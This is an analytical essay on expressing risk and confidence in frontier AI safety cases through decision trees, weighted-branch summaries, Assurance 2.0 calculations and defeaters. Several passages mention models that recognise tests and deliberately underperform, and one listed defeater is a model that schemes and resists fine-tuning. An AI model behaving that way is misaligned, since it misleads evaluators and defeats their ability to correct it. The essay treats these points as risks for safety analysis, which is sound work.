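None of these changes takes the total below 5.6 per cent, so the developer should add safeguards in every case. Releasing the model as it is would become the better choice only if the chance of poor elicitation fell to about 4 per cent.

Varying one number at a time can make a conclusion look more robust than it is. If the first two numbers in the table are both 0.1, the total falls to 4.9 per cent and the choice changes. If both are at the top of their ranges, the total is about 20 per cent. The choice also depends on the losses. If the loss from releasing a dangerous model as it is were 60 instead of 100, the two options would be almost equal, at 5.95 and 5.99. So two people who agree on every probability in the tree could still disagree about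 the release because they value the harm differently.

McNamee and Celona recommend starting with a simple tree, using sensitivity analysis to find which numbers matter, and adding detail only there. On that advice, the developer should do more work on elicitation and the size of the loss before considering whether 2 per cent should be 1 per cent.

### Objections to detailed trees

Even this small tree needs six probabilities and three losses, and the developer has no record of past cases from which to calculate any of them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that data on harm from AI is scarce, and rely on structured questioning of experts. But McNamee and Celona report that people usually give ranges that are much too narrow, and advise asking them about extreme outcomes before asking for a best guess.

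Anyone who releases the model as it is still makes a judgement about the chance, even if they leave the numbers out. Given these losses, they are acting as though it were below 5.6 per cent. With the tree, a colleague can at least see which assumption she disagrees with.

A related worry is false precision. "9.9 per cent" looks like a measurement, and Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to numbers, especially precise ones. In an extreme case, a nuclear industry dispute that began in 1969, engineers had to estimate how often a reactor would fail to shut down when needed. Wellock reports that General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. A safety adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, accused the company of using "fake probabilities".

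According to a later NRC history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), limited data made the original Reactor Safety Study's calculations uncertain, but the study's executive summary hid this by presenting very low accident probabilities with confidence.

One response is to use ranges instead of single figures. Murray and colleagues ask for a most likely value and an interval for each quantity, then run simulations that draw values from those ranges to produce a spread of results. In the invented example, "roughly 5 to 20 per cent" would represent the uncertainty better than 9.9. Touzet and colleagues describe a further step, in which the analyst draws a family of risk curves to show how far the experts disagree. Ranges don't fully solve the problem, because an overconfident expert will give a range that is too narrow.

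The history of the Reactor Safety Study also suggests that a tree can be useful for finding weak points and comparing options even when its total is doubtful. The NRC partially rejected the study in 1979, but Wellock writes that it had identified safety weaknesses that led to the accident at Three Mile Island, and that the study's reputation later recovered. The introduction to the NRC's handbook on fault trees cites a review group's view that engineers could and should use the method more widely. In the example, the importance of elicitation is a safer conclusion than the figure of 9.9 per cent.

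Possibilities missing from the tree are harder to deal with, because a sensitivity analysis can only vary what is already there. The example has no branch for a model that recognised the test and held back. Readers are unlikely to notice such a gap. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people different versions of a fault tree for a car that fails to start. Participants were "quite insensitive" to what was missing. They also thought a branch more important when it was split into two. An author could therefore unintentionally make the doubt about elicitation look larger by splitting it into separate branches for tools and token budgets.

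The usual remedy is to add an explicit "something else" branch. Suppose the developer gives it a probability of 0.05 and thinks that on this branch the model has a 30 per cent chance of being over the threshold. The overall chance of being over the threshold rises only from 9.9 to 10.9 per cent. But if the developer has confirmed that elicitation was full, the extra branch raises the chance from 4.4 to 5.7 per cent, just above the break-even point. The developer would then add safeguards whatever the elicitation check showed, so the value of the check would fall from 0.83 to zero.

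The probability on such a branch is a guess, and it is probably too low. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, note that people who see a fault tree with branches removed don't transfer all of the missing probability to the "all other" branch. A developer who relies on this branch should try several values for it, especially when the total is close to the break-even.

Finally, detailed trees soon become too big to check. In a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, Richard de Neufville notes that five choices with five outcomes each give 25 paths, and that repeating the process gives more than 600. He concludes that decision analysis is good for simple problems but gets "too messy" for complicated ones. The invented example grows more slowly because its questions have only two answers, but six independent doubts would still produce 64 combinations and need 70 probabilities.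 A board member could ask where each of the example's current six probabilities came from in a few minutes, but she is unlikely to do that for 70.

A Bayesian network can store the same information more compactly when many of the doubts don't affect one another. McNamee and Celona suggest a simpler approach, which is to ask whether an extra branch would change the result or add insight. They caution against drifting from "a model adequate to make a choice" to a "good model of reality". By that standard, the author can leave out much of the detail, and may even merge the four combinations into two before showing the tree to anyone else.

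## What does a summary in a few weighted branches keep, and what does it leave out?

A weighted-branch summary is a short list of possibilities that exclude one another. Each has a weight, which is the probability that it is the true one, and a chance that the model is over the threshold if it is. To make one from the invented tree, the developer keeps the combination of full elicitation and valid proxies as one branch and merges the other three combinations into a second. The tests are then either sound or misleading:

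```
                   Weight   Chance over threshold   Product
Tests sound         0.56            2%               0.011
Tests misleading    0.44           20%               0.088

Total                                                0.099
```

The 20 per cent is the average chance across the three merged combinations, with each counted according to how likely it is:

(0.24 × 0.10 + 0.14 × 0.20 + 0.06 × 0.60) / 0.44 = 0.20

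The total is still 9.9 per cent. By the law of total probability, we can calculate the chance of an event by taking a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities, multiplying each one's weight by the chance of the event within it, and adding the results. Merging branches does some of that addition early.

### An older use of two branches

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the same form to examine scientific arguments that some catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

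P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A scientist who calculates a risk of one in a billion has estimated only P(X | A), the risk if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

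This possibility is not far-fetched. Physicists once put the yearly risk that a particle collider at Brookhaven would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance that it was flawed. The collider had been running for five years when two other researchers found a gap in the reasoning. (Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower still.)

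In the invented example, misleading tests account for 8.8 of the 9.9 percentage points. The two-branch form therefore turns doubt about an inability argument into a probability that the model is dangerous, which the argument tree alone could not do. This form needs one extra number, the chance that the model is over the threshold if the tests are misleading. Ord and colleagues consider this kind of number the hardest part of the formula to estimate, but argue that even crude estimates can change how people see a risk.

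### The immediate choice

The developer gets the same expected losses from the summary as from the full tree, 9.9 if it releases the model as it is and 6.0 if it adds safeguards. The details the summary leaves out don't change these figures because the losses depend only on whether the model is over the threshold.

Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, gives the general rule that someone who is unsure what probability to assign to an event, and must decide without learning more, should use the mean of the probabilities they consider possible. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* concludes from similar reasoning that describing uncertainty about probabilities achieves nothing when someone must take final action on present information. By that standard, the developer could replace even two branches with the single figure "9.9 per cent".

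But few decisions about AI models are final in this sense. The developer can usually run another test or delay the release, and it will probably have another model to assess within months. The information it lost by merging the branches then starts to matter.

### Choosing the next test

A second developer could have the same numbers with the two doubts exchanged. It would be 80 per cent sure of its proxies and 70 per cent sure of its elicitation. It would put the chance that the model is over the threshold at 20 per cent if only the proxies are invalid and at 10 per cent if only the elicitation fell short. Its two-branch summary would be identical to the first developer's.

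The two companies should nevertheless run different checks next. For the first, checking the elicitation is worth 0.83 and checking the proxies alone is worth nothing. For the second, these values are reversed. Someone who had only the summary could not tell which check each company should run.

She could still work out that settling both doubts together would reduce the expected loss by 1.8, from 6.0 for choosing now to an average of 4.2. If the tests proved sound, the developer would release the model as it is, with an expected loss of 2. If they proved misleading, it would add safeguards, with an expected loss of 7. The summary keeps this figure of 1.8 because safeguards are the better choice in all three of the merged combinations. Merging combinations that call for the same action is therefore less harmful than merging those that don't.

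A different pair of branches would have kept the value of the elicitation check:

| Branch | Weight | Chance over threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation was full | 0.8 | 4.4% |
| Elicitation fell short | 0.2 | 32% |

The total is again 9.9 per cent, and this summary is no longer than the first. But it leaves out the proxies, so readers can't use it to work out the value of settling both doubts. An author with room for only two branches should probably base the split on whichever fact the developer could find out next.

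### Taking in new evidence

Suppose the developer now confirms that elicitation was full. In the detailed tree, the chance that the model is over the threshold falls to 4.4 per cent, low enough to release it without safeguards.

Someone with only the "sound or misleading" summary cannot calculate this. She can see that the weight on misleading tests should fall, but not that it should fall to 0.30. The chance within that branch also falls, from 20 to 10 per cent, because the worst combinations have dropped out. If she guessed the new weight correctly but kept the 20 per cent, she would get a total of 7.4 per cent and add safeguards that the full tree shows are unnecessary.

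If the developer confirms that elicitation was full, the original summary is compatible with any probability between 2 and 9.9 per cent that the model is over the threshold, assuming that a flaw in testing never makes this less likely. If poor elicitation was the developer's only doubt, the probability falls to 2 per cent. If the developer was already sure of the elicitation, it stays at 9.9 per cent. The break-even point lies between these figures, so the developer cannot make the choice from the summary alone. The developer needs to keep the full tree and make a new summary after each finding.

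### The 60 per cent case

An average of 20 per cent also hides a 6 per cent chance that both the elicitation and the proxies failed, in which case the model is more likely than not to be over the threshold. A board member might want to know about this case, even though reporting it separately does not change the expected loss from a single release.

It does make a difference when the developer releases several models. Howard shows that the chance of repeated events depends on more than the mean. Suppose the developer tests two models in the same way, so that any flaw in the testing affects both, but the models are otherwise independent. The original figures then give:

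| What the developer works from | Chance that both models are over | Chance the second is over if the first proves to be |
|---|---|---|
| The single figure, 9.9% | 1.0% | 9.9% |
| Two branches | 1.8% | 18% |
| Four combinations | 3.0% | 30% |

The last column matters most once one model turns out to be over the threshold. The developer then learns that its testing was probably poor, and should be much more worried about any other model that passed the same tests. Howard finds the same effect in nuclear power, where one plant's failure can significantly raise the probability that another in the group will fail. Two branches capture part of this effect, which a single percentage leaves out entirely.

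### Options and harms

The summary leaves out the developer's options and their losses. To compare two options, the developer had to take the losses from the full tree, where safeguards add a loss of 5 and cut the harm from 100 to 10. A reader who sees only the weights and percentages can't work out the break-even point. This omission is the easiest to fix, because one more sentence can state the options and losses.

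Differences in harm between the merged combinations are harder to restore. A model that went undetected because elicitation was poor and the proxies were invalid might be far more capable than one that only just crosses the threshold. If the loss from releasing the model without safeguards is 300 in that combination and still 100 in the others, the expected loss from doing so rises from 9.9 to 17.1.

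The summary should give the expected loss for each branch rather than the average harm. This means calculating the expected loss for each combination first and then averaging the results. In the branch that merges three combinations, the expected loss is 36. Multiplying the average probability that the model is over the threshold (20 per cent) by the average loss if it is (about 127) gives only about 25. That figure is too low because the harm is greatest in the combination where the model is most likely to be over the threshold.

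### Doubts that go together

So far, the developer has treated poor elicitation and invalid proxies as independent, with a 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 per cent chance of both. If the separate probabilities stay at 20 and 30 per cent but the two failures occur together 15 per cent of the time, the total chance of being over the threshold rises to 12.8 per cent:

| Chance that both fail | Weight on "tests sound" | Chance over threshold if tests mislead | Total |
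|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (never together) | 0.50 | 14% | 8.0% |
| 6% (independent) | 0.56 | 20% | 9.9% |
| 15% | 0.65 | 33% | 12.8% |
| 20% (poor elicitation always comes with invalid proxies) | 0.70 | 43% | 14.4% |

If a company's policy required it to act at 10 per cent, it would act in the third case but not the second, even though its separate estimates for elicitation and proxies are the same in both. The total would reach 10 per cent if the chance of both failing rose only from 6 to 6.25 per cent, because each extra percentage point of joint failure adds about a third of a point to the total.

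When the two failures are more closely linked, they overlap more, which leaves more cases in which nothing went wrong and so raises the weight on sound tests. The total chance of being over the threshold also rises, because the two failures are much worse together than apart, so looking only at the weight on sound tests would be misleading. If the chance of being over the threshold when both fail were 28 per cent instead of 60, the total would be 8 per cent however closely the failures were linked.

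The link between the failures also changes which tests are worth running. When the failures occur together 15 per cent of the time, checking the proxies alone is worth about 1.4 instead of nothing, almost as much as checking the elicitation. This is because finding that the proxies are valid now makes it more likely that the elicitation was good too.

The error comes from calculating the 0.56 as 0.8 times 0.7, without asking whether the same thing could cause both failures. Summarising doesn't cause it, since two branches with weights of 0.65 and 0.35 give the correct 12.8 per cent. The detailed tree had the same fault because it used 0.7 for valid proxies whether or not elicitation was full. In the linked case, it should have 0.81 after full elicitation and 0.25 after poor elicitation. The detailed tree's advantage is that a reader can see the two identical numbers and object to them.

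Links of this kind are common. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), part of the safety case rests on the claims that a company will detect new kinds of cyberattack, revise its safety case and take the system offline, each within a few days. The three jobs might share a budget, a team and the same research, so a funding cut could weaken all of them. In an older example from Ord and colleagues, Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years without knowing about radioactive decay, and this gap in the physics of his day also made his model of the cooling Earth wrong.

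According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), simpler risk models often treat their variables as independent or only weakly related. Bayesian networks can represent dependencies between variables, but they are hard to scale up, and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for them. For two doubts, the author needs only one extra number, the chance that both problems occurred. If she can't estimate it, she can still report the range in the table above, from 8.0 to 14.4 per cent.

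### The case for short summaries

Despite these losses, the summary is easier to check than the full tree. It has only three probabilities to dispute (one weight and two chances), and anyone can check the arithmetic by hand. A critic who thinks the developer trusts its tests too much can calculate how much her objection changes the total. Moving 0.1 of the weight from "sound" to "misleading" adds 1.8 points, and raising the chance in the misleading branch from 20 to 30 per cent adds 4.4 points.

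Direct comparisons of short and detailed trees in AI safety cases are hard to find. Barrett and colleagues make a related comparison between simple and elaborate ways of combining confidence in the parts of an argument. They find that the simple methods need less information and that non-technical decision-makers can follow them and even verify the results. They suggest these methods may be better for low-stakes analyses with little information, where a complex method would add limited value. They also criticise the simple methods for assuming independence and giving every claim equal importance. Their findings concern arguments rather than trees of outcomes, and rest on their own analysis of one small part of a cyber safety case.

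Short summaries also make it easier to compare models. Two detailed trees may have few branches in common if the developer used different tests for each model, but "sound" and "misleading" apply to both. Suppose the next model's summary has a weight of 0.4 on sound tests with a 5 per cent chance of being over the threshold, and 0.6 on misleading tests with a 30 per cent chance. The total has doubled to 20 per cent, and a board can see that the developer now trusts its tests less and estimates a higher risk in both branches. The comparison is fair only if the labels mean the same thing each time. If the second team calls a test "misleading" when the model recognises it as a test, and the first team never considered that possibility, some of the apparent change comes from the different definitions.

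Another reason to keep the summary short is that the detail may be invented. A developer with no real basis for choosing 10, 20 and 60 per cent learns nothing by writing them down, and might give a more honest answer by estimating the 20 per cent directly. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) takes a similar view of its model of how much an AI system helps attackers. The model is deliberately simple and its inputs are highly uncertain, but the paper considers an uncertain model generally more helpful than none. It advises caution when a safety case is very sensitive to the model's details, and warns that very conservative assumptions could amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

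Even a figure of 20 per cent may imply more knowledge than the analyst has. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) points out that a probability of 25 per cent can come from someone who has strong evidence on both sides or from someone who knows almost nothing. It proposes three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the bad outcome will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. If an analyst trusts a source only partly, she scales down the first two numbers and adds the remainder to ignorance. In the invented example, with a weight of 0.56 on sound tests, this gives about 0.01 for the model being over the threshold, 0.55 for it being below, and 0.44 for ignorance. The evidence that the model is over the threshold is very weak, but 45 per cent of the weight (0.01 plus 0.44) is compatible with it being over.

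This is a fair picture of what misleading tests leave unknown, but the developer can't use it to decide what to do, because the break-even point of 5.6 per cent lies well inside the range from 1 to 45 per cent. Converting the three numbers back into a probability doesn't help either, because Lohn's formula leaves out the ignorance and gives 2 per cent, as if the tests were certainly sound. He acknowledges that different methods of combining such numbers can give different and sometimes strange results, and that analysts have more practice at estimating probabilities. His approach is more useful as a warning beside the 20 per cent than as a replacement for it.

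Coarse bands are another way to avoid false precision. Murray and colleagues describe a method that assigns likelihoods to bands that span orders of magnitude. But a band from 1 to 10 per cent would contain the break-even point, and it would group 9.9 per cent with 2 per cent while separating it from 12.8 per cent.

### Using both forms

A developer can use the summary for some purposes and the full tree for others. *We made a map of the doom debate* presents an interactive probability tree about AI catastrophe in which readers can collapse or expand the branches below any point. A safety case could do something similar by putting the two-branch summary at the front and the full tree in an appendix. How finely to divide a risk model is one of the field's open questions, according to Jackson and colleagues.

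Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) offer a sensible test in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They accept a simplification if someone demonstrates that it is "true enough for the decision in hand". The developer can apply this test by making each decision with both forms and comparing the answers. In the invented example, the answers match for the immediate release and differ once the developer has checked the elicitation.

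| | Detailed decision tree | Two-branch summary (sound or misleading) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Spread | Shows chances of 2, 10, 20 and 60% | Shows 2 and 20%, which hides the 60% case |
| Dependence | Has a place for linked probabilities, which readers can check | Correct if the author allowed for it in the weights, but readers can't check |
| Next test | Gives a value for each check, alone or together | Gives only the value of settling both doubts |
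| Updating | Falls to 4.4% if elicitation was full | Could be anything from 2 to 9.9% |
| Choices | Includes the options and the loss from each | Leaves them out unless the author adds them |
| Readability | Six probabilities, three losses and 16 end points | Three probabilities on two lines |

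## Can confidence in a safety argument be given as a number?

The developer in the invented example gave "tests sound" a weight of 0.56 by multiplying its confidence in the elicitation by its confidence in the proxies. A real safety case has many more uncertain claims. Since 2020, Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, have worked on Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and judging how far to trust them. The method includes ways to calculate confidence as a number, but Bloomfield and Rushby rely on that number less than on the rest of the method.

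### Logic before numbers

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) examine an argument from four perspectives: its logical soundness, the probabilities of its claims, the objections to it, and the risks that remain.

The author first arranges each step of the argument so that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must also be true. This usually requires a side-claim, which is a condition the step depends on. For example, "the model fails the proxy tasks" supports "the model cannot carry out the attack" only if the proxy tasks are no harder than the attack. An assessor then judges the argument either sound or unsound, with no degrees in between.

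Test results can't prove a claim in this way, so the assessor gives each of the lowest-level claims a probability based on the evidence. If the probability is high enough, she treats the claim as true when checking the logic. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) also want her to check how much the evidence added to her confidence, since she may have been nearly sure of the claim before seeing it.

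A high confidence figure can come mostly from what was assumed before testing. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an invented example in which correct software would pass a set of tests 98.5 per cent of the time and faulty software would pass 33 per cent of the time. Software that passes is 99.5 per cent likely to be correct, but the example's other figures imply that it was already about 98.5 per cent likely to be correct before testing. An inability argument has the same weakness if a dangerous model would often fail the capability tests too.

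Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step. Barrett and colleagues describe three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a report that the model has carried out the attack. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, for instance that the testers' software was faulty. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the step from evidence to claim, perhaps that the test network was nothing like a real one. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it.

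Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) tied confidence to the number and severity of the defeaters that a safety case's author had resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes a score of this kind, the "Baconian probability", which is written 7|10 if the author has resolved seven out of ten defeaters. Despite its name, the score is only a count, so an author who thought of only three defeaters and resolved them all would score 3|3, which looks better than 9|10 from a more thorough review.

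Some doubts will remain however hard the reviewers work. For example, a system designed to survive two faults might one day have three. The assessor can accept such doubts if the risk from them is small, both individually and in total. Ten minor warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable where a hundred would not be.

### Two ways to combine the lowest claims

Suppose that an argument has passed all these checks. It rests on ten claims, all of them needed, and the assessor is 95 per cent sure of each. Bloomfield and Rushby originally offered two ways to work out her confidence in the whole:

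- Multiply the confidences: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60 per cent.
- Add up the doubts: 10 × 0.05 = 0.50, so confidence is at least 50 per cent.

Multiplication assumes that the claims are independent. Adding up the doubts makes no assumption about how they are related, so it gives only the minimum confidence. With ten claims that each carry a 5 per cent doubt, confidence falls to 50 per cent if no two claims ever fail together, because each doubt is then a separate way for the argument to fail. If the claims can fail only all at once, from a single cause, confidence is 95 per cent. Barrett and colleagues wrongly state that both methods assume independence.

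### What the 60 per cent measures

The 60 per cent is the probability that all ten supporting claims are true. As in the power-grid example, it is not the probability that the model is below the capability threshold, because the model could still be below it even if one of the claims were false.

Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence in a claim as the probability that it is true. But for an argument like this one, the calculation gives only a lower limit on that probability, since a conclusion can be true even when one of its supports is false. Barrett and colleagues treat the limit as the probability itself by assuming that the supporting claims are necessary as well as sufficient, which is usually wrong for an inability argument.

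Barrett and colleagues explain confidence with the example of a weather forecaster whose sunny forecasts come true 19 times out of 20. The analogy is a little misleading because the forecaster's 95 per cent success rate includes days when her reasoning was wrong and the sun shone anyway.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the same formula as Ord and colleagues to turn confidence in the argument into a probability that the model is dangerous. The formula has one term for the case where the argument holds and one for the case where it fails.

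Suppose the argument has a 60 per cent chance of holding, and the model has a 1 per cent chance of being above the threshold if it does. The total then depends heavily on what the developer believes about the other case:

| Chance the model is above the threshold if the argument fails | Overall chance it is above |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 60% | 24.6% |

### Trying the method on a cyber argument

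In February 2025, Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the AI Security Institute's template for a cyber inability argument. For the calculations they used only the fragment about detecting a new kind of attack and taking the system offline, which the company has to do within seven days. Each of the three steps has some evidence and a side-claim about whether that evidence is relevant or reliable. The probabilities are hypothetical:

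| Step | Evidence | Side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revise the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Take the system offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A seventh element, the side-claim that the company loses no time between steps, has a probability of 0.8. Multiplying all seven probabilities gives about 17 per cent. The other method gives a lower bound of zero because the doubts add up to 1.5, which is more than 1.

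Barrett and colleagues made up the inputs, so the 17 per cent is not an estimate for any real company. More generally, overall confidence of 95 per cent requires about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of the seven elements, whichever method one uses. It is hard to see what evidence could justify that much confidence that executives would switch off a profitable system within a day. The fragment is also only a small part of the safety case, and 95 per cent may be far too low for a serious danger.

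Barrett and colleagues therefore agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that these totals are useful for comparing versions of an argument but can't be trusted as absolute values. They still think that producing the numbers can improve a safety case. The fragment suggests that doing so can make assumptions explicit. An author who gives each element a probability has to write down the assumption that no time is lost between steps, and a reviewer can then ask what happens if the revised safety case goes unread over a weekend.

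They also suggest putting a probability into the claim. The developer could argue that harm above a stated size has at most a stated chance of happening, rather than that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This claim is weaker, so the developer may be able to support it with more confidence. It also amounts to a risk threshold, so tests of the system's abilities would no longer be enough to support it.

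### A panel of simulated experts

The probabilities for the lowest claims often have to come from expert judgement. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available, so they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as technology futurist and macroeconomist.

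Each simulated expert gave a probability from 0 to 100 per cent. The process stopped once the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to experts whose answers had varied least between rounds.

Barrett and colleagues first tried the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. They report that the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. This is encouraging, but good calibration doesn't guarantee informative forecasts. A forecaster who gave every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of events that happened, could be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

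They then asked the panel how likely it was that each of eight defeaters in the cyber template would hold up:

| Defeater | Probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Aggregated scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut down | 67% |
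| Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure | 66% |
| Developers have limited sight of enhancements to the model | 62% |
| The model schemes and resists fine-tuning | 19% |

If these doubts were independent, the chance that none of them proved justified would be about 0.03 per cent. Barrett and colleagues expect that a developer would remove or reduce most of them with further work on the safety case.

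Over ten repeat runs, the figures had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 points, which Barrett and colleagues count in the method's favour. But 50 instances of one model share the same training and probably the same blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people. Seven of the eight answers also lie within 11 points of one another, which suggests that the panel barely distinguished between these doubts. Some of the questions are also vague. One is whether cyber risks *may* outpace monitoring, which is almost certain, so a probability of 71 per cent is hard to interpret without specifying by how much and for how long. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts for now, perhaps with help from models.

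### Deciding which doubt to tackle first

Barrett and colleagues also propose an order for investigating defeaters. The developer starts with any that threaten the logic of the argument, then takes those that would force the widest changes to the system or the safety case. It ranks the rest with a score:

score = (probability the defeater holds up + gain in confidence if it doesn't) / effort to investigate

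Each term can also have a weight. In one example, one defeater is that new attacks may go undetected for weeks, and another is that staff may not follow the shutdown procedure under pressure. Refuting the first would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 17 to 25 per cent, and refuting the second would raise it to 20 per cent. With hypothetical figures for probability and effort, the scores are 1.38 and 0.85, so the developer should investigate undetected attacks first.

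The formula is flawed because it adds probability to gain, so a defeater can score highly even if it makes no difference to the conclusion. The doubt about undetected attacks would still score 1.25 and come first if refuting it gained nothing. Barrett and colleagues notice that the probabilities are much larger than the gains, and recommend testing different weights. If the developer has a decision tree, the value it gives for each check is a better guide.

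### A revised method

Multiplying confidences and adding doubts share an awkward feature, which is that every extra claim lowers the total. A thorough author who spells out 30 assumptions gets a worse score than a careless one who spells out five. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use. Since December 2025 they have instead chosen the calculation according to how the claims support the conclusion. Their example has three claims with confidences of 90, 85 and 80 per cent:

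| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and may be related in any way | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All are needed, and are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each step builds on the one before | Multiply, using the confidence in each step if the earlier ones succeed | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the problem | Take the average | 85% |
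| All answer the same doubts | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each is an independent reason for the same conclusion | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three claims can therefore give a confidence anywhere from 55 to 99.7 per cent, so the figure means little unless the author explains which calculation she used and why.

An inability argument usually needs all of its main claims, so its total will tend to be low under the new method too. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the seven-day fragment and decided that multiplication was right after all, because each step depends on the last. They got 22 per cent. (They left out the side-claim about delays, which would have brought the figure back to 17.)

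Multiplying the doubts could suit a claim supported by two different kinds of evidence, such as automated tests and a trial with novices. If each leaves a 10 per cent doubt and they would fail for unrelated reasons, the combined doubt is 1 per cent. But a model that recognises tests might deliberately underperform in both, and the doubt could then stay close to 10 per cent.

### The case against quantification

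In a 2017 review in *Safety Science*, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for quantifying confidence in safety arguments. When they altered the examples that each method's inventors had used, many of the methods no longer gave sensible results.

In one example, the argument depended on a complete list of hazards, yet cutting confidence in the list from 85 to 0.01 per cent lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5 to 86.4 per cent. In another, averaging the confidence in two claims, one at 95 per cent and one at 50, gave 72.5 per cent. When Graydon and Holloway split the stronger claim into ten, each still at 95 per cent, the average rose to 90.9 per cent. They concluded that such methods of calculating confidence "require further validation" before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

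Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results because they calculate confidence only after an assessor has found the argument sound, and no assessor would accept a hazard list that she was 0.01 per cent sure of. They also multiply the result by the confidence in the side-claim, so doubt about the list lowers the result proportionally. They call the second example contrived because ten smaller pieces of evidence would each justify less confidence than the whole.

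Their answer about the hazard list is convincing. But an average can still hide a weak claim if the assessor doesn't find it weak enough to reject. For example, she might accept the claim "the testers got the model's best performance" with 80 per cent confidence. Averaged with 19 other claims at 99 per cent, it gives an overall figure of about 98 per cent. Assurance 2.0 sets no general standard for how much evidence is enough, as Barrett and colleagues point out, so the result depends heavily on the assessor's judgement.

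Graydon and Holloway also found that proponents usually illustrate these methods with examples instead of testing them against experiments or historical records. Bloomfield and Rushby support their new method with worked examples too. We therefore don't know whether arguments that score 95 per cent are right more often than arguments that score 80.

Many practitioners share these doubts. Of the 19 whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods, five had no clear opinion and one was positive.

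Both words and numbers can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, and the Challenger disaster, where managers trusted numerical estimates over their engineers' worries. They see a limited role for numbers, mainly in comparing arguments, finding weak points and deciding how much effort to put into a less critical system.

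### Is the argument worth measuring?

Feakins and colleagues, who approach the subject from established safety engineering, make the more basic objection that safety cases for frontier AI mostly try to justify a model after the developer has built it. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that successful test flights are only part of the evidence. A safety case written at the end can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company already meant to do. Any confidence figure for such a case would measure an argument built to reach a fixed conclusion.

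Bloomfield and Rushby concede part of this objection, noting that it may be impossible to explain after the fact why an AI system is safe, because such systems lack the kind of design that could provide the reasons. The objection applies less to inability arguments than to most others, because they rest on what the finished model can do, which testers have to measure at the end. Earlier decisions could still strengthen an inability argument. For example, a model's failure on biology tests would be stronger evidence of inability if the developer had kept dangerous biology out of the training data.

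Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyber template for supporting its claim about new kinds of attack with evidence but no argument in between. Barrett and colleagues had already begun to fill that gap by building an argument under the claim, which includes the seven-day fragment. Their work also showed how low the confidence could be.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that companies will produce high-assurance safety cases, which would justify great confidence that the risk is very low. According to Feakins and colleagues, he also thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence throughout development.

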